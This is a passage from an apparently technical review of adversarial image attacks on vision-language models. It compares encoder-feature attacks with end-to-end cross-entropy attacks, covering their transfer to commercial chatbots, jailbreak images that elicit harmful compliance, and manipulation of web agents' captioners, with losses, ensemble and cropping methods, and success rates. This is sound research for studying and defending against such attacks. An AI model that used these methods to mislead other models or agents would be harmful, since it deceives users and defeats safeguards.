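APGD did more damage than VEAttack on both question sets when the image was optimised for that set. The 13-point difference on VQAv2 is too large to be due to chance. VEAttack did more damage in all six cases where APGD's image was tested on a different task from the one it was optimised for. The gap was largest when the model captioned images that APGD had optimised for VQAv2. The captions kept about half their score, compared with 6 per cent under VEAttack.

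This is the pattern in the two-feature example. The cross-entropy attack uses the perturbation budget to change whatever the chosen answer depends on, and another task may depend on something else. VEAttack uses it to move the features as far as possible, which damages much of what all the tasks have in common.

VQAv2 and OK-VQA both consist of questions with short answers, but the end-to-end attack did more damage to each with images made for captions than with images made for the other. On OK-VQA, the caption images left accuracy at 25.7 per cent, against 41.7 for the VQAv2 images. A caption describes the main contents of a picture, while an answer may be a single word such as "two" or "red", so making a caption wrong probably requires changing more of the features that other questions also depend on.

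The number of questions also affects how long an attack takes. If users might ask ten questions about a photograph, an attacker who runs APGD separately for each needs about three minutes, compared with six seconds for one run of VEAttack. The ten runs also produce ten images, and the attacker has to know which one to show. Optimising a single image over several prompts, as in Cross-Prompt Attack, avoids this problem but still requires the full model.

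Not every encoder attack is as weak as VEAttack on VQAv2. VT-Attack lowered accuracy there to 21.4 per cent with 1,000 rounds, compared with 25.3 per cent for APGD, which had the questions and answers in its loss. In the PA-Attack paper, VT-Attack lowered accuracy to 28.3 per cent with only 150 rounds. It also did more damage than VEAttack on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, where accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent under VT-Attack and 37.6 per cent under VEAttack. On OpenFlamingo, VEAttack did more damage, lowering accuracy to 32.8 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for VT-Attack.

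It is not clear why VT-Attack does so well on LLaVA's answers and comparatively badly on its captions. The distance measure may be part of the reason. VT-Attack doesn't use cosine on the patch tokens, and VEAttack also did more damage on VQAv2 at this budget with KL divergence than with cosine. The result does show that attacks on features are not always worse than cross-entropy at changing answers.

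### Adding the language model to the feature loss

End-to-end attacks have two advantages over encoder attacks. They have access to the language model, and their loss contains the answer. Mei and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these advantages. They extended VEAttack's loss to cover the language model's hidden states as well as the encoder's features, still without using a correct caption.

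| Loss | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | Flickr30k, 2/255 | Flickr30k, 4/255 | Time, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| encoder only | 10.8 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 6.3 | 52 min |
| encoder and language model | 12.3 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 3 h 11 min |

The larger loss did slightly less damage on COCO and slightly more on Flickr30k, and took almost four times as long. Access to the language model did little to help an attack that only pushed the model's internal values away from their original values. This suggests that cross-entropy is strong on questions mainly because its loss includes the answer.

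However, the experiment covered only captions, and the encoder-only attack had already removed more than 90 per cent of the score on COCO at 2/255, so there was little left to gain. A test on VQAv2 would have been much more informative, because the encoder-only attack leaves half of the clean score there at 4/255.

### When the language model already knows the answer

A model can answer some questions without the image. In an example from Mei and colleagues where PA-Attack failed, the user asked what colour the zebras on the grass were, and the model answered that they were black and white. The question mentions zebras, and a language model's training text often describes their colour. The attack may have completely destroyed the zebras in the visual features without changing the answer.

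VEAttack also failed on a question about the brand of a monitor. Mei and colleagues attribute this failure to the attack itself, because it had not altered the information about the brand. Both cases count the same in an accuracy score, but only the second is evidence that the attack left the image features intact.

Prior knowledge may explain why larger perturbation budgets reduce VQAv2 accuracy so little. At 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, VEAttack left accuracy at 42.9, 38.4 and 36.3 per cent, and PA-Attack left it at 33.9, 32.5 and 31.9 per cent. If many of the remaining correct answers are guesses based on the question, distorting the image features further can't remove them. These accuracies aren't a strict lower limit for encoder attacks, though, since VT-Attack went well below them.

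Mei and colleagues looked for the cause in the language model's attention. When LLaVA wrote captions, the average attention from its output tokens was 0.10 to the image tokens and 0.35 to the user's instruction. When it answered VQAv2 questions, the figures were 0.08 and 0.47. This is consistent with the idea that answers depend more on the wording of the question. However, the difference in attention to the image is small, and attention is only an indirect measure of influence.

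Cross-entropy attacks can overcome this kind of knowledge. The vector $v$ comes back through the language model, so the attack can search for features that make "black and white" improbable even when the question mentions zebras. The ensemble's score on VQAv2 was zero, so all 500 questions could be attacked successfully, including any that the model could have answered without the image.

Encoder attacks are also less effective against question answering on some newer models. Mei and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B at 8/255 with 300 rounds. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about space and position in everyday scenes, PA-Attack lowered Qwen3-VL's score from 73.3 to 57.0 and InternVL2's from 62.5 to 43.4. It lowered Qwen3-VL's score on ODinW-13, a test of finding objects in pictures, from 35.5 to 9.8. A model can earn points on a question by guessing, but it is hard to locate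 an object without using the image. The tests didn't include a cross-entropy attack on either model, so they don't show whether its lead on questions is as large as on LLaVA-1.5.

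## Which attack carries over to models the attacker has not seen?

The encoder attacks on LLaVA had a large advantage because the attacker had an exact copy of its vision encoder. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the encoders in their commercial models, so an attacker has to optimise the image on other models and hope that it transfers.

Encoder attacks now transfer well. In three papers from 2026, they made commercial models describe a scene of the attacker's choosing in 67 to 77 per cent of attempts on average. There is far less evidence on end-to-end attacks. Encoder attacks did better in the two tests that allow a rough comparison, but the attacks in each test differed in more than their objective.

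### An early comparison on Google's Bard

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran one of these tests in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* They altered 100 photographs by up to 16/255 and asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to describe them. Their "image embedding attack" used squared error to push the images' features in three vision encoders away from their clean values. Their "text description attack" used cross-entropy to raise the probability of a target sentence in three vision-language models.

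An attack counted as a success only if Bard misidentified the main object. The encoder attack succeeded on 22 per cent of the images and the end-to-end attack on 10 per cent. Bard made no such mistakes on the clean photographs. The test used 100 images, so the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be small.

The attacks also had different goals. The encoder attack was untargeted, while the end-to-end attack had to push the models towards one particular sentence. Dong and colleagues chose a targeted loss because a model pushed away from one correct description can give another correct one. This made the end-to-end attack's task harder, but the scoring did not consider whether Bard produced the target sentence.

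The choice of surrogates is a bigger problem. The encoder attack used three different encoders: CLIP's, BLIP-2's and an ordinary vision transformer. The end-to-end attack used three vision-language models, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, but in effect only one encoder, because the last two take theirs from BLIP-2.

A smaller test in the same paper suggests how much the number of encoders matters. Out of 20 images, the encoder attack fooled Bard on at most one when it used a single encoder, two or three when it used two encoders, and four when it used three. An encoder attack limited to BLIP-2's encoder might have done no better than the end-to-end attack, so the gap on Bard may come from the number of encoders rather than the objective. Dong and colleagues themselves suggest that vision encoders resemble each other more than language models do.

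They also tested the images from the encoder attack on three other chatbots. The attack succeeded on 26 per cent of images with Bing Chat, 45 per cent with GPT-4V and 86 per cent with ERNIE Bot, so success depends heavily on the chatbot. They didn't test the images from the end-to-end attack on these chatbots.

### Aiming at a text or at a picture

An attacker who targets the vision encoder and wants the model to give a particular description can match the image's features to those of a text or another image. Zhao and colleagues compared the two options in their 2023 paper, using a method known as AttackVLM. Given a target such as "A living room with ocean views", one version moves the image's features towards CLIP's vector for that text. The other generates an image from the text and moves the features towards those of the generated image.

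Aiming at the text looks far better on the surrogate. With the RN50 version of CLIP, altered images aimed at the text had an average similarity of 0.576 to the target text, compared with 0.239 for those aimed at the drawing. The drawings themselves scored only 0.261, so the 0.576 probably comes from quirks of that encoder.

The order reversed on the victims. These scores measure how similar the victim's reply is to the target text, with changes of up to 8/255:

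| Victim | Clean image | Aimed at text | Aimed at picture | Aimed at picture, then refined with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Aiming at the picture worked better than aiming at the text on all six victim models. The size of the gap on BLIP is uncertain because the paper reports identical text-version results for BLIP and BLIP-2 under all five scoring models, so one row may be a copying error. The gap was smaller on the other victims. Neither version had much effect on LLaVA or on Img2Prompt, a system that describes the image in words for a separate language model.

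The last column is for an attacker who can send images to the victim and read the replies. Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between the victim's reply to image $x$ and the target text. The attacker can't compute the gradient of $s$, but can estimate it by trying $N$ small random changes $\sigma\delta_n$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[s(x+\sigma\delta_n)-s(x)\big]\,\delta_n$$

Changes that bring the reply closer to the target get a positive weight and the others a negative one. Like an end-to-end attack, this objective depends on the victim's reply, but it doesn't require access to the victim's parameters. It raised LLaVA's score from 0.400 to 0.542 and Img2Prompt's from 0.476 to 0.791. Both models were therefore vulnerable to small targeted changes, and the images made with CLIP had failed because they didn't transfer. The drawback is that the attack needs many queries. Zhao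 and colleagues used 100 for each estimate.

### One CLIP encoder may not fool another

VEAttack, which cut LLaVA's caption score by 94 per cent, shows how much can depend on having the right encoder. Mei and colleagues optimised images on the standard CLIP ViT-L/14 and gave them to models with that encoder and to models with others. They allowed twice as large a change when the encoders differed:

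| Victim | Victim's encoder | Budget | COCO score, clean | COCO score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | same CLIP | 8/255 | 115.5 | 3.7 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | same CLIP | 8/255 | 79.7 | 3.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2's | 16/255 | 96.7 | 55.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | its own | 16/255 | 132.3 | 124.9 |
| Qwen-VL | a larger CLIP | 16/255 | 138.5 | 131.2 |

MiniGPT-4 lost 43 per cent of its score, but mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL lost only 5 or 6 per cent. Part of that small drop may come from comparing clean scores on the full dataset with attacked scores on 500 images. Qwen-VL's encoder is a version of CLIP, so a shared training method did not make the attack transfer.

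Images optimised on encoders trained to resist attacks transferred much better in the same tests. With ordinary encoders, though, VEAttack works well against models that use the surrogate's encoder but poorly against most others. The experiment doesn't include images from an end-to-end attack on LLaVA, so it can't show whether those would transfer better.

### A captioner against a set of encoders

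The other comparison involves web agents, programs that use a language model to browse websites and act for a user. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, built 200 tasks in which a seller or another user of a website tries to mislead someone else's agent, for example into misjudging a product's colour or putting the wrong item in the basket. The attacker could change only one image, by at most 16/256, and that image usually took up less than 5 per cent of the page.

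All the agents in this comparison used GPT-4o, whose weights the attacker didn't have. Some also used a captioner, a smaller open model that described the page's images for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues attacked the captioner end to end, by raising the probability of a misleading caption. For agents without an open captioner, they optimised the image on four CLIP encoders, with a loss that rewarded similarity to a text the attacker wanted and penalised similarity to one the attacker didn't want.

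| Attack | Source of the agent's captions | Misleading captions (%) | Attacker's goal reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| end-to-end, on the captioner | open captioner | 92 | 31 |
| four CLIP encoders | GPT-4o | 38 | 19 |
| four CLIP encoders | none | – | 10 |

The end-to-end attack did the most damage, but its 92 per cent is a white-box result because the attack used the weights of the agent's captioner. It had to influence GPT-4o only through the caption, whereas the CLIP attack had to transfer to GPT-4o's own image processing.

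Wu and colleagues also tested a defence that comes close to a fair comparison of the two attacks. GPT-4o wrote a caption for each image separately, which replaced the captioner's if the two disagreed. The end-to-end attack's success rate fell to nearly zero, evidently because its images fooled the captioner but not GPT-4o. Images from the CLIP attack, however, made GPT-4o write a misleading caption 38 per cent of the time.

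This is better evidence than the Bard test in one respect, because both attacks aimed at a chosen text. But the end-to-end attack again used a single model, and Wu and colleagues had tuned only the CLIP attack for transfer. An end-to-end attack on four captioners might have done better.

The attack's success also depends on the page around the image. In a simulation, the CLIP attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time when the image was large relative to the screenshot and no text described it, but only 13 per cent when the image was small and text on the page described the original. High success rates on single images therefore may not carry over to an agent that sees a whole page.

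### What several surrogates, crops and local matching add

Most recent attacks on commercial models build on M-Attack, a 2025 method that moves the features of an altered image towards those of a target image. It uses several encoders at once and compares random crops of the images. Later methods keep this approach but change which features they compare.

Using several encoders discourages changes that work on only one of them. Suppose change A raises the similarity to the target by 0.5 on encoder 1 and does nothing on any other, while change B raises it by 0.2 on every encoder. An attacker who has only encoder 1 chooses A. If the attacker averages over encoder 1 and two others, A gains 0.17 and B gains 0.2, so the attacker chooses B. B is also more likely to work on a model whose encoder is private. Papers call such a set of encoders an ensemble, which is different from the end-to-end "ensemble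 attack" on LLaVA.

Averaging can still favour a change that works on too few encoders. With only two encoders, A averages 0.25 and beats B. O-Attack, introduced by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, therefore subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \mu(\delta) - \lambda\,\sigma^2(\delta)$$

$\mu$ is the average similarity to the target over all encoders and crops, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. A's two gains, 0.5 and 0, have a variance of 0.0625. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores 0.1875 and B scores 0.2, so with just two encoders the attacker chooses B.

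Random crops similarly make the attack less dependent on position. Each round takes a different piece of the altered image, enlarges it and compares it with the target. A pattern that works only when it lines up with one encoder's grid of patches will fail on most crops. Cropping therefore helps with unseen models, which may resize or divide an image in ways the attacker doesn't know. Jia and colleagues also vary the altered image's brightness and colour balance between rounds. Their method, IAU-FOA, averaged 85.5 per cent success on 100 pairs of images with six commercial models, and 67.5 per cent without these variations.

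Local matching compares parts of the two images as well as their overall summaries. IAU-FOA does this with the clusters and optimal transport described earlier, and its success rate fell to 69.2 per cent when Jia and colleagues removed local matching. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, whose method needs less computation and compares only the patches that already match best. PRAF-Attack also starts with a coarse version of the target picture and adds detail as the search goes on.

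But local matching isn't essential. O-Attack compares only class tokens with the target, and on average it did at least as well as the other two. This is surprising because attacking LLaVA's patch tokens did much more damage than attacking its class token. The LLaVA attacks used the victim's own encoder and pushed features away from their clean values, so the best features to attack may depend on whether the attacker has that encoder.

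O-Attack takes the class token from several late layers, not just the last. In the O-Attack paper, Nie and colleagues found that some late layers of CLIP resembled the victim models' encoders more closely than its final layer did, although they could check this only on two open models. PRAF-Attack also uses earlier layers. Removing the step that selects them cut its average success on five models from 81.4 to 62.8 per cent, and its success on GPT-5.4 from 69 to 36 per cent.

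The same paper suggests that text, though a poor target alone, is useful alongside a picture. Zhao and colleagues had found that aiming at a text transferred worse than aiming at a picture. O-Attack aims at both, and removing the text lowered its average success rate on six models from 81.4 to 64.2 per cent.

Attacks designed to transfer to unseen models take longer. PRAF-Attack took about 109 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, and an earlier version of IAU-FOA took 245. VEAttack took about 6 seconds per image on LLaVA, even with a slower card. The speed of encoder attacks mostly helps an attacker who already knows which encoder to attack.

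### Results on commercial models in 2026

The three papers use nearly the same test. Each pairs each of 1,000 photographs with a target picture and alters the photograph by up to 16/255. The victim model describes both the altered photograph and the target, and a language model rates how similar the two descriptions are from 0 to 1. A rating of about 0.5 or more counts as a success.

| Attack | Victims | Average success (%) | Lowest and highest (%) | Best earlier attack, average (%) |
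|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Attack | 10 | 77.1 | 62.3–85.7 | 65.5 |
| IAU-FOA | 6 | 75.0 | 67.2–82.2 | 58.9 |
| IAU-FOA, newer models | 5 | 66.7 | 55.7–81.2 | 45.2 |
| PRAF-Attack | 6 | 75.1 | 60.8–92.5 | 66.9 |

O-Attack's ten victim models include GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. The paper counts all ten as commercial, though it describes some, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, as open-weight. The attack didn't use their weights. Jia and colleagues ran the test on five newer models in August 2026. Success rates ranged from 55.7 per cent on GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6 per cent on Claude Opus 5.

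These rates measure whether the victim describes roughly the right subject. The PRAF-Attack paper's rating instructions tell the judge to ignore fine details and focus on whether both descriptions are about the same thing. The rates don't show that an attacker can choose the victim's words, as an end-to-end attacker can on LLaVA.

It would also be a mistake to rank the three attacks by their averages, because the papers get different results even for the same older methods. These are the success rates on GPT-5.4, in per cent:

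| Attack | O-Attack paper | IAU-FOA paper | PRAF-Attack paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 29.1 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
| M-Attack-v2 | 46.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| MPCAttack | 43.5 | 39.0 | 38.3 |
| the paper's own attack | 77.2 | 67.2 | 60.8 |

All three older methods scored higher in the O-Attack paper than in the other papers, so part of O-Attack's lead over the other new attacks may come from how that paper ran its test. Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. On Gemini 3.1, M-Attack-v2 succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time in the O-Attack paper and 43.8 per cent in the PRAF-Attack paper. The papers use their own random target pictures, don't all use the same surrogates for the older methods, and may have tested different versions of the model. Comparisons within one paper are safer. In its own paper's main test, each new attack beats the older ones on every commercial model.

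Newer models aren't consistently harder to attack. PRAF-Attack succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and 60.8 per cent on GPT-5.4, but its success rate rose from 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 to 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model either. When Nie and colleagues set GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64 to 70 per cent.

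The images also affect question answering. Nie and colleagues altered 300 photographs from the VQAv2 question set and asked six commercial models the original questions. Average accuracy fell from 60.7 to 16.1 per cent. VEAttack left LLaVA's accuracy at 38.4 per cent, even though the attack used a copy of the model's encoder. The models, questions and budgets differ, but the kind of attack may also contribute to the gap. A model that interprets a cow as a street market answers about the wrong scene, whereas VEAttack scrambles the features, so the model has to guess.

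Transfer still needs a large perturbation. O-Attack's average success on the six models was 81.4 per cent at 16/255, 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 47.7 per cent at 8/255. With full access to LLaVA, 2/255 was enough to force exact sentences every time. Some published methods barely transfer. AnyAttack and Chain of Attack, both from 2025, averaged 2.1 and 0.6 per cent success on the ten models in the O-Attack paper, at 16/255 or under their original settings.

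### The missing end-to-end baseline

In the main comparisons of their papers, O-Attack, IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack beat older methods that also match features or generate images from them. The results are strong evidence that encoder attacks can transfer to commercial models. But these comparisons don't include an end-to-end attack, so they don't show that one with the same surrogates and crops would do worse.

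Some recent work uses the output of a vision-language model, though not as the loss. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) cover parts of an image and see how an open model's description changes. Their method, VISTA, then concentrates the perturbation on the parts that matter most to the description, but still optimises it on the features of several encoders. They report a highest success rate of 93 per cent on commercial models they hadn't queried beforehand, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

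Some direct evidence suggests that images from end-to-end attacks transfer badly. The paper on VMA, which controls single tokens, acknowledges poor transfer to other architectures, and the attack on the web agent's captioner failed once GPT-4o wrote the captions. But each of those images was made against only one model, and VEAttack's images also had little effect on Qwen-VL when they were made against only one encoder.

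A fair test would attack several open vision-language models with different encoders in two ways. One attack would use cross-entropy on a description of the target picture, and the other would match the target picture's features in the same models' encoders. Both would use the same photographs, crops, perturbation budget and number of rounds, and be tested on the same unseen models. The cross-entropy attack would take much longer because every round would also run all the language models, which may be why the recent papers leave it out.

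## Why would feature attacks transfer where end-to-end attacks often fail?

Feature attacks probably transfer better mostly because their goal is easier. They make a picture of a cow resemble a picture of a bus to the vision encoder, and every vision-language model has learned to describe buses. The end-to-end attacks that transferred worst were meant to make models comply with any request, which has little to do with what a picture shows. But nobody has tested the two objectives with the same goal, surrogates and search method, so the objective itself may still explain part of the difference.

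Early attacks of both kinds transferred poorly. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) called transfer between large multimodal models "still very limited". Encoder attacks now mislead commercial models most of the time, but end-to-end attacks have no similar record of success.

### Forty models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran the largest test of end-to-end transfer. They looked for "jailbreak" images, which make a model help with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Their loss was the cross-entropy of a compliant reply $r_n$ to each request $t_n$, added up over all the requests and all the surrogate models $k$:

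$$J(x) = -\sum_k \sum_n \log p_k(r_n \mid x, t_n)$$

One image therefore had to work for every request. The study covered more than 40 open models with various encoders and language models, and the pixels could take any value.

When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against a single model, the attack always succeeded on that model, in fewer than 500 steps. The image had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. They then optimised images against three sets of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its set, including for requests not used in the optimisation, and failed on every model outside the set.

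They found some transfer, but only between near-identical models. Four models started with the same CLIP encoder, the same Vicuna language model and the same random projector weights, and differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image made on one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and useful replies from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the model it was made on. An image made on eight models closely related to a target usually worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack.

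The exception was a model whose developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model. It started from the same components as the related models, but no image transferred to it, even when optimized against a set of eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that how a model feeds the encoder's output into its language model strongly affects transfer.

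Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transfer is impossible, and they say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. But they dispute an earlier report of success by Niu and colleagues, which counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't open with a standard refusal. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA the prompt from that report's showcase example without an image, it wrote nearly the same answer.

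### The rotation argument

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It argues that attacks on a model's input (data-space attacks) can transfer, but attacks on its internal activations (representation-space attacks) can transfer only if the two models arrange their features in similar ways.

In their mathematical example, a network turns an input $x$ into $H$ features, $\phi(x)$, and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network stores the same information in rotated form, with features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input.

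Take two features and a rotation of 90 degrees. If the first network has weights (1, 0), the second has weights (0, −1):

| Change | First network's features | Output | Second network's features | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4) | 3 | (4, −3) | 3 |
| add (−1, 0) to the activations | (2, 4) | 2 | (3, −3) | 3 |
| change the input so that the first network's features become (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 2 | (4, −2) | 2 |

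Adding (−1, 0) to the activations lowers the first network's output but doesn't change the second's. Changing the input lowers both outputs equally, because the second network applies its own rotation to the new input.

For a limit on the length of the activation change, the most damaging change to the first network points along $w$. The share of the damage that carries over to the second is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

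where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, $R$ is positive half the time and negative half the time, so the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. The typical size of $R$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which passes vectors of length $H = 4{,}096$ to its language model, this is 0.012, so the second network would typically show about 1.2 per cent of the effect. By the paper's bound, the chance that it shows at least 10 per cent is less than three in a billion.

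The typical effect falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of features, so halving it takes four times as many features. Only the chance of a large effect falls exponentially, though Gupta and colleagues write that the harm itself does. They also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

### Tests on real networks

To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seed and reached about 95 per cent accuracy. For 20 images of one class, the researchers searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They applied it either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers, and optimised it on one, three, five or seven networks.

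The pixel perturbations worked about as well on unseen networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. The activation perturbations worked on the surrogates but mostly failed on unseen networks. First-layer perturbations sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks' features had not yet diverged much. Neither more surrogates nor a larger perturbation helped.

The smallest limit on the pixel attacks was 0.25, or about 64/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 as usual. This is four times the largest budget in most attacks on vision-language models, so the experiment is better evidence that activation attacks fail to transfer than that small pixel changes succeed.

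A test on language models supports the condition about similar features. Gupta and colleagues optimised a "soft prompt", 80 vectors fed directly into the language model in place of words. These prompts rarely worked on independently developed models, but they transferred well between 13 versions of one Llama model fine-tuned in different amounts and ways. The average cosine similarity between features was above 0.9 for pairs of those versions and below 0.05 for independent models.

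For vision-language models, they compared the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images after the projector and found low cosine similarity between every pair of models. Their second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was nevertheless high for some groups of models. CKA compares how images relate to each other within each model and ignores rotations. Two rotated copies of the same features would have a low cosine similarity and a high CKA, so the models in those groups may have features that are roughly rotated copies of each other.

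They also skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the projected features directly, using only the language model, and these features did transfer. They concluded that the language models respond to such features in similar ways, and that the projectors prevent image attacks from transferring because each converts the same image into different features.

### Which kind of attack is an encoder attack?

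An encoder attack is a data-space attack by the paper's definition, like the last row of the example with two networks, because it changes pixels and uses features only to measure progress. A representation-space attack adds numbers to a model's activations, which someone who can only submit an image can't do.

The mathematics therefore predicts that an encoder attack transfers perfectly in the ideal case. Let $f_S$ be the surrogate's encoder and $f_V$ the victim's, and suppose that $f_V(x) = Q^{-1} f_S(x)$ for every image. If the attacker matches the target picture exactly on the surrogate, then

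$$f_S(x+\delta) = f_S(x_{\text{target}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_V(x+\delta) = f_V(x_{\text{target}})$$

The victim's projector was trained on the victim's own features, so the rotation causes no problem. But real encoders are not exact rotations of each other, especially on altered images. VEAttack's images, made on one CLIP encoder, barely affected Qwen-VL, which has a larger one.

But an end-to-end attack also changes pixels, so the definition places both attacks in the same category. To explain Schaeffer's result, Gupta and colleagues argue more loosely that text is the real input of a vision-language model and that an image acts like a disturbance to its activations. The same argument would apply to an encoder attack, whose effects pass through the same projector. Their account therefore predicts that both attacks transfer or that neither does, depending on whether one uses the definition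 or the looser argument.

The rotation argument is more useful when two models share a frozen encoder. An altered image produces identical features in both, and the models differ only in how they process those features. Each model has its own vector $v$, the direction in which a small change to the features changes the loss fastest. An end-to-end attack on model A moves the features roughly along A's vector, as far as the pixels allow. The effect on model B depends on the angle between the two models' vectors. For two unrelated directions in the space of LLaVA's 589,824 patch-token values, the cosine of that angle would typically be about 0.001.

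For ordinary content, the two directions must be related, because both models have learned from captioned photographs to describe a bus when the encoder's features indicate one. But their training gives no reason to expect that the same features, if any, would make both models comply with every request. This would explain why sharing an encoder did not help Schaeffer's images transfer, and why an attack that imitates a real picture could still succeed. This explanation is an inference from both studies, neither of which measured the angles between these directions.

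### Two conditions for transfer

According to Zhang and colleagues, for an encoder attack to transfer, the perturbation must change the features in the victim's encoder as well as in the surrogate, and that change must alter the victim's answer.

The second condition can't hold without the first, but separating them helps show where an attack failed. A victim with the surrogate's exact encoder automatically meets the first condition, so Schaeffer's images must have failed at the second on such models. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) makes the same point about models that generate images from features. An attack on these models succeeds only if the generated image shows the target, so matching the target's features isn't enough.

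The earlier comparison of the patches that matter most to CLIP and to LLaVA was one of several. Zhang and colleagues also compared other encoders, and a map from Grad-ECLIP, a method that marks the patches most relevant to a caption. Chance would again give an overlap of about 0.11:

| Maps compared | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and LLaVA | 0.109 | 0.024 |
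| CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and SigLIP | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| caption map and LLaVA | 0.223 | 0.325 |
| caption map and SigLIP | 0.164 | 0.206 |

Most overlaps between models are close to chance, and the caption map agrees with LLaVA about twice as well as either CLIP map. Hiding the patches that the caption map marks also removed more of the key words from a model's caption than hiding random patches did.

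However, the maps don't reliably predict which surrogate will work. The two CLIP encoders' maps overlap with LLaVA's by almost the same small amount. Yet Zhang and colleagues' own attack succeeded on LLaVA for 55.4 per cent of images when they made it on ViT-L/14, LLaVA's own encoder, and for only 36.6 per cent when they made it on ViT-B/16.

That attack is the Grounding-Driven Attack, or GDA. It uses the caption map to decide where to spend the perturbation budget. If $g_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$ and $\bar g$ the average relevance, the pixel's limit is

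$$\epsilon_i = r\epsilon + (1-r)\,\epsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\bar g}$$

With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $r = 0.2$, an irrelevant pixel can change by up to 1.6/255, and one with twice the average relevance by up to 14.4/255. The loss pushes the image's features away from the caption's features and from their values in the clean image. It also pushes the patches for each noun in the caption, such as "a dog", away from what they originally represented.

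In captioning, GDA succeeded on 55.4 per cent of images with LLaVA, 39.0 with Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2 with InternVL3, compared with 46.0, 31.4 and 31.6 for VT-Attack. When every pixel had the same limit, GDA's rates fell to 48.8, 31.2 and 35.4. Much of its lead therefore comes from being allowed to make larger changes where they matter.

### When both attacks only have to spoil a caption

The same paper includes a rough comparison of the two objectives with an easy goal. Zhang and colleagues ran Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted cross-entropy attack on BLIP-2 and several encoder attacks on CLIP ViT-L/14, all at 8/255. They gave the images to other models and asked a judge model whether each caption could reasonably describe the original photograph. These are the percentages of captions that failed:

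| Victim | Victim's encoder | End-to-end, made on BLIP-2 | Feature distance, made on CLIP | VT-Attack, made on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | same CLIP | 59.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| LLaVA | same CLIP | 28.4 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 26.8 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| InternVL3 | its own | 23.0 | 24.2 | 31.6 |
| Kimi-VL | its own | 23.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 84.4 | 26.0 | 27.6 |

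The encoder attacks did much better on the two models that contain the surrogate's encoder, and the end-to-end attack did much better on BLIP-2, its own surrogate. On the other three models, which were new to both kinds of attack, the end-to-end attack did about as well as the plain feature-distance attack, and VT-Attack was ahead by 5 to 9 points. With 1,000 photographs, chance could produce a gap of about 4 points.

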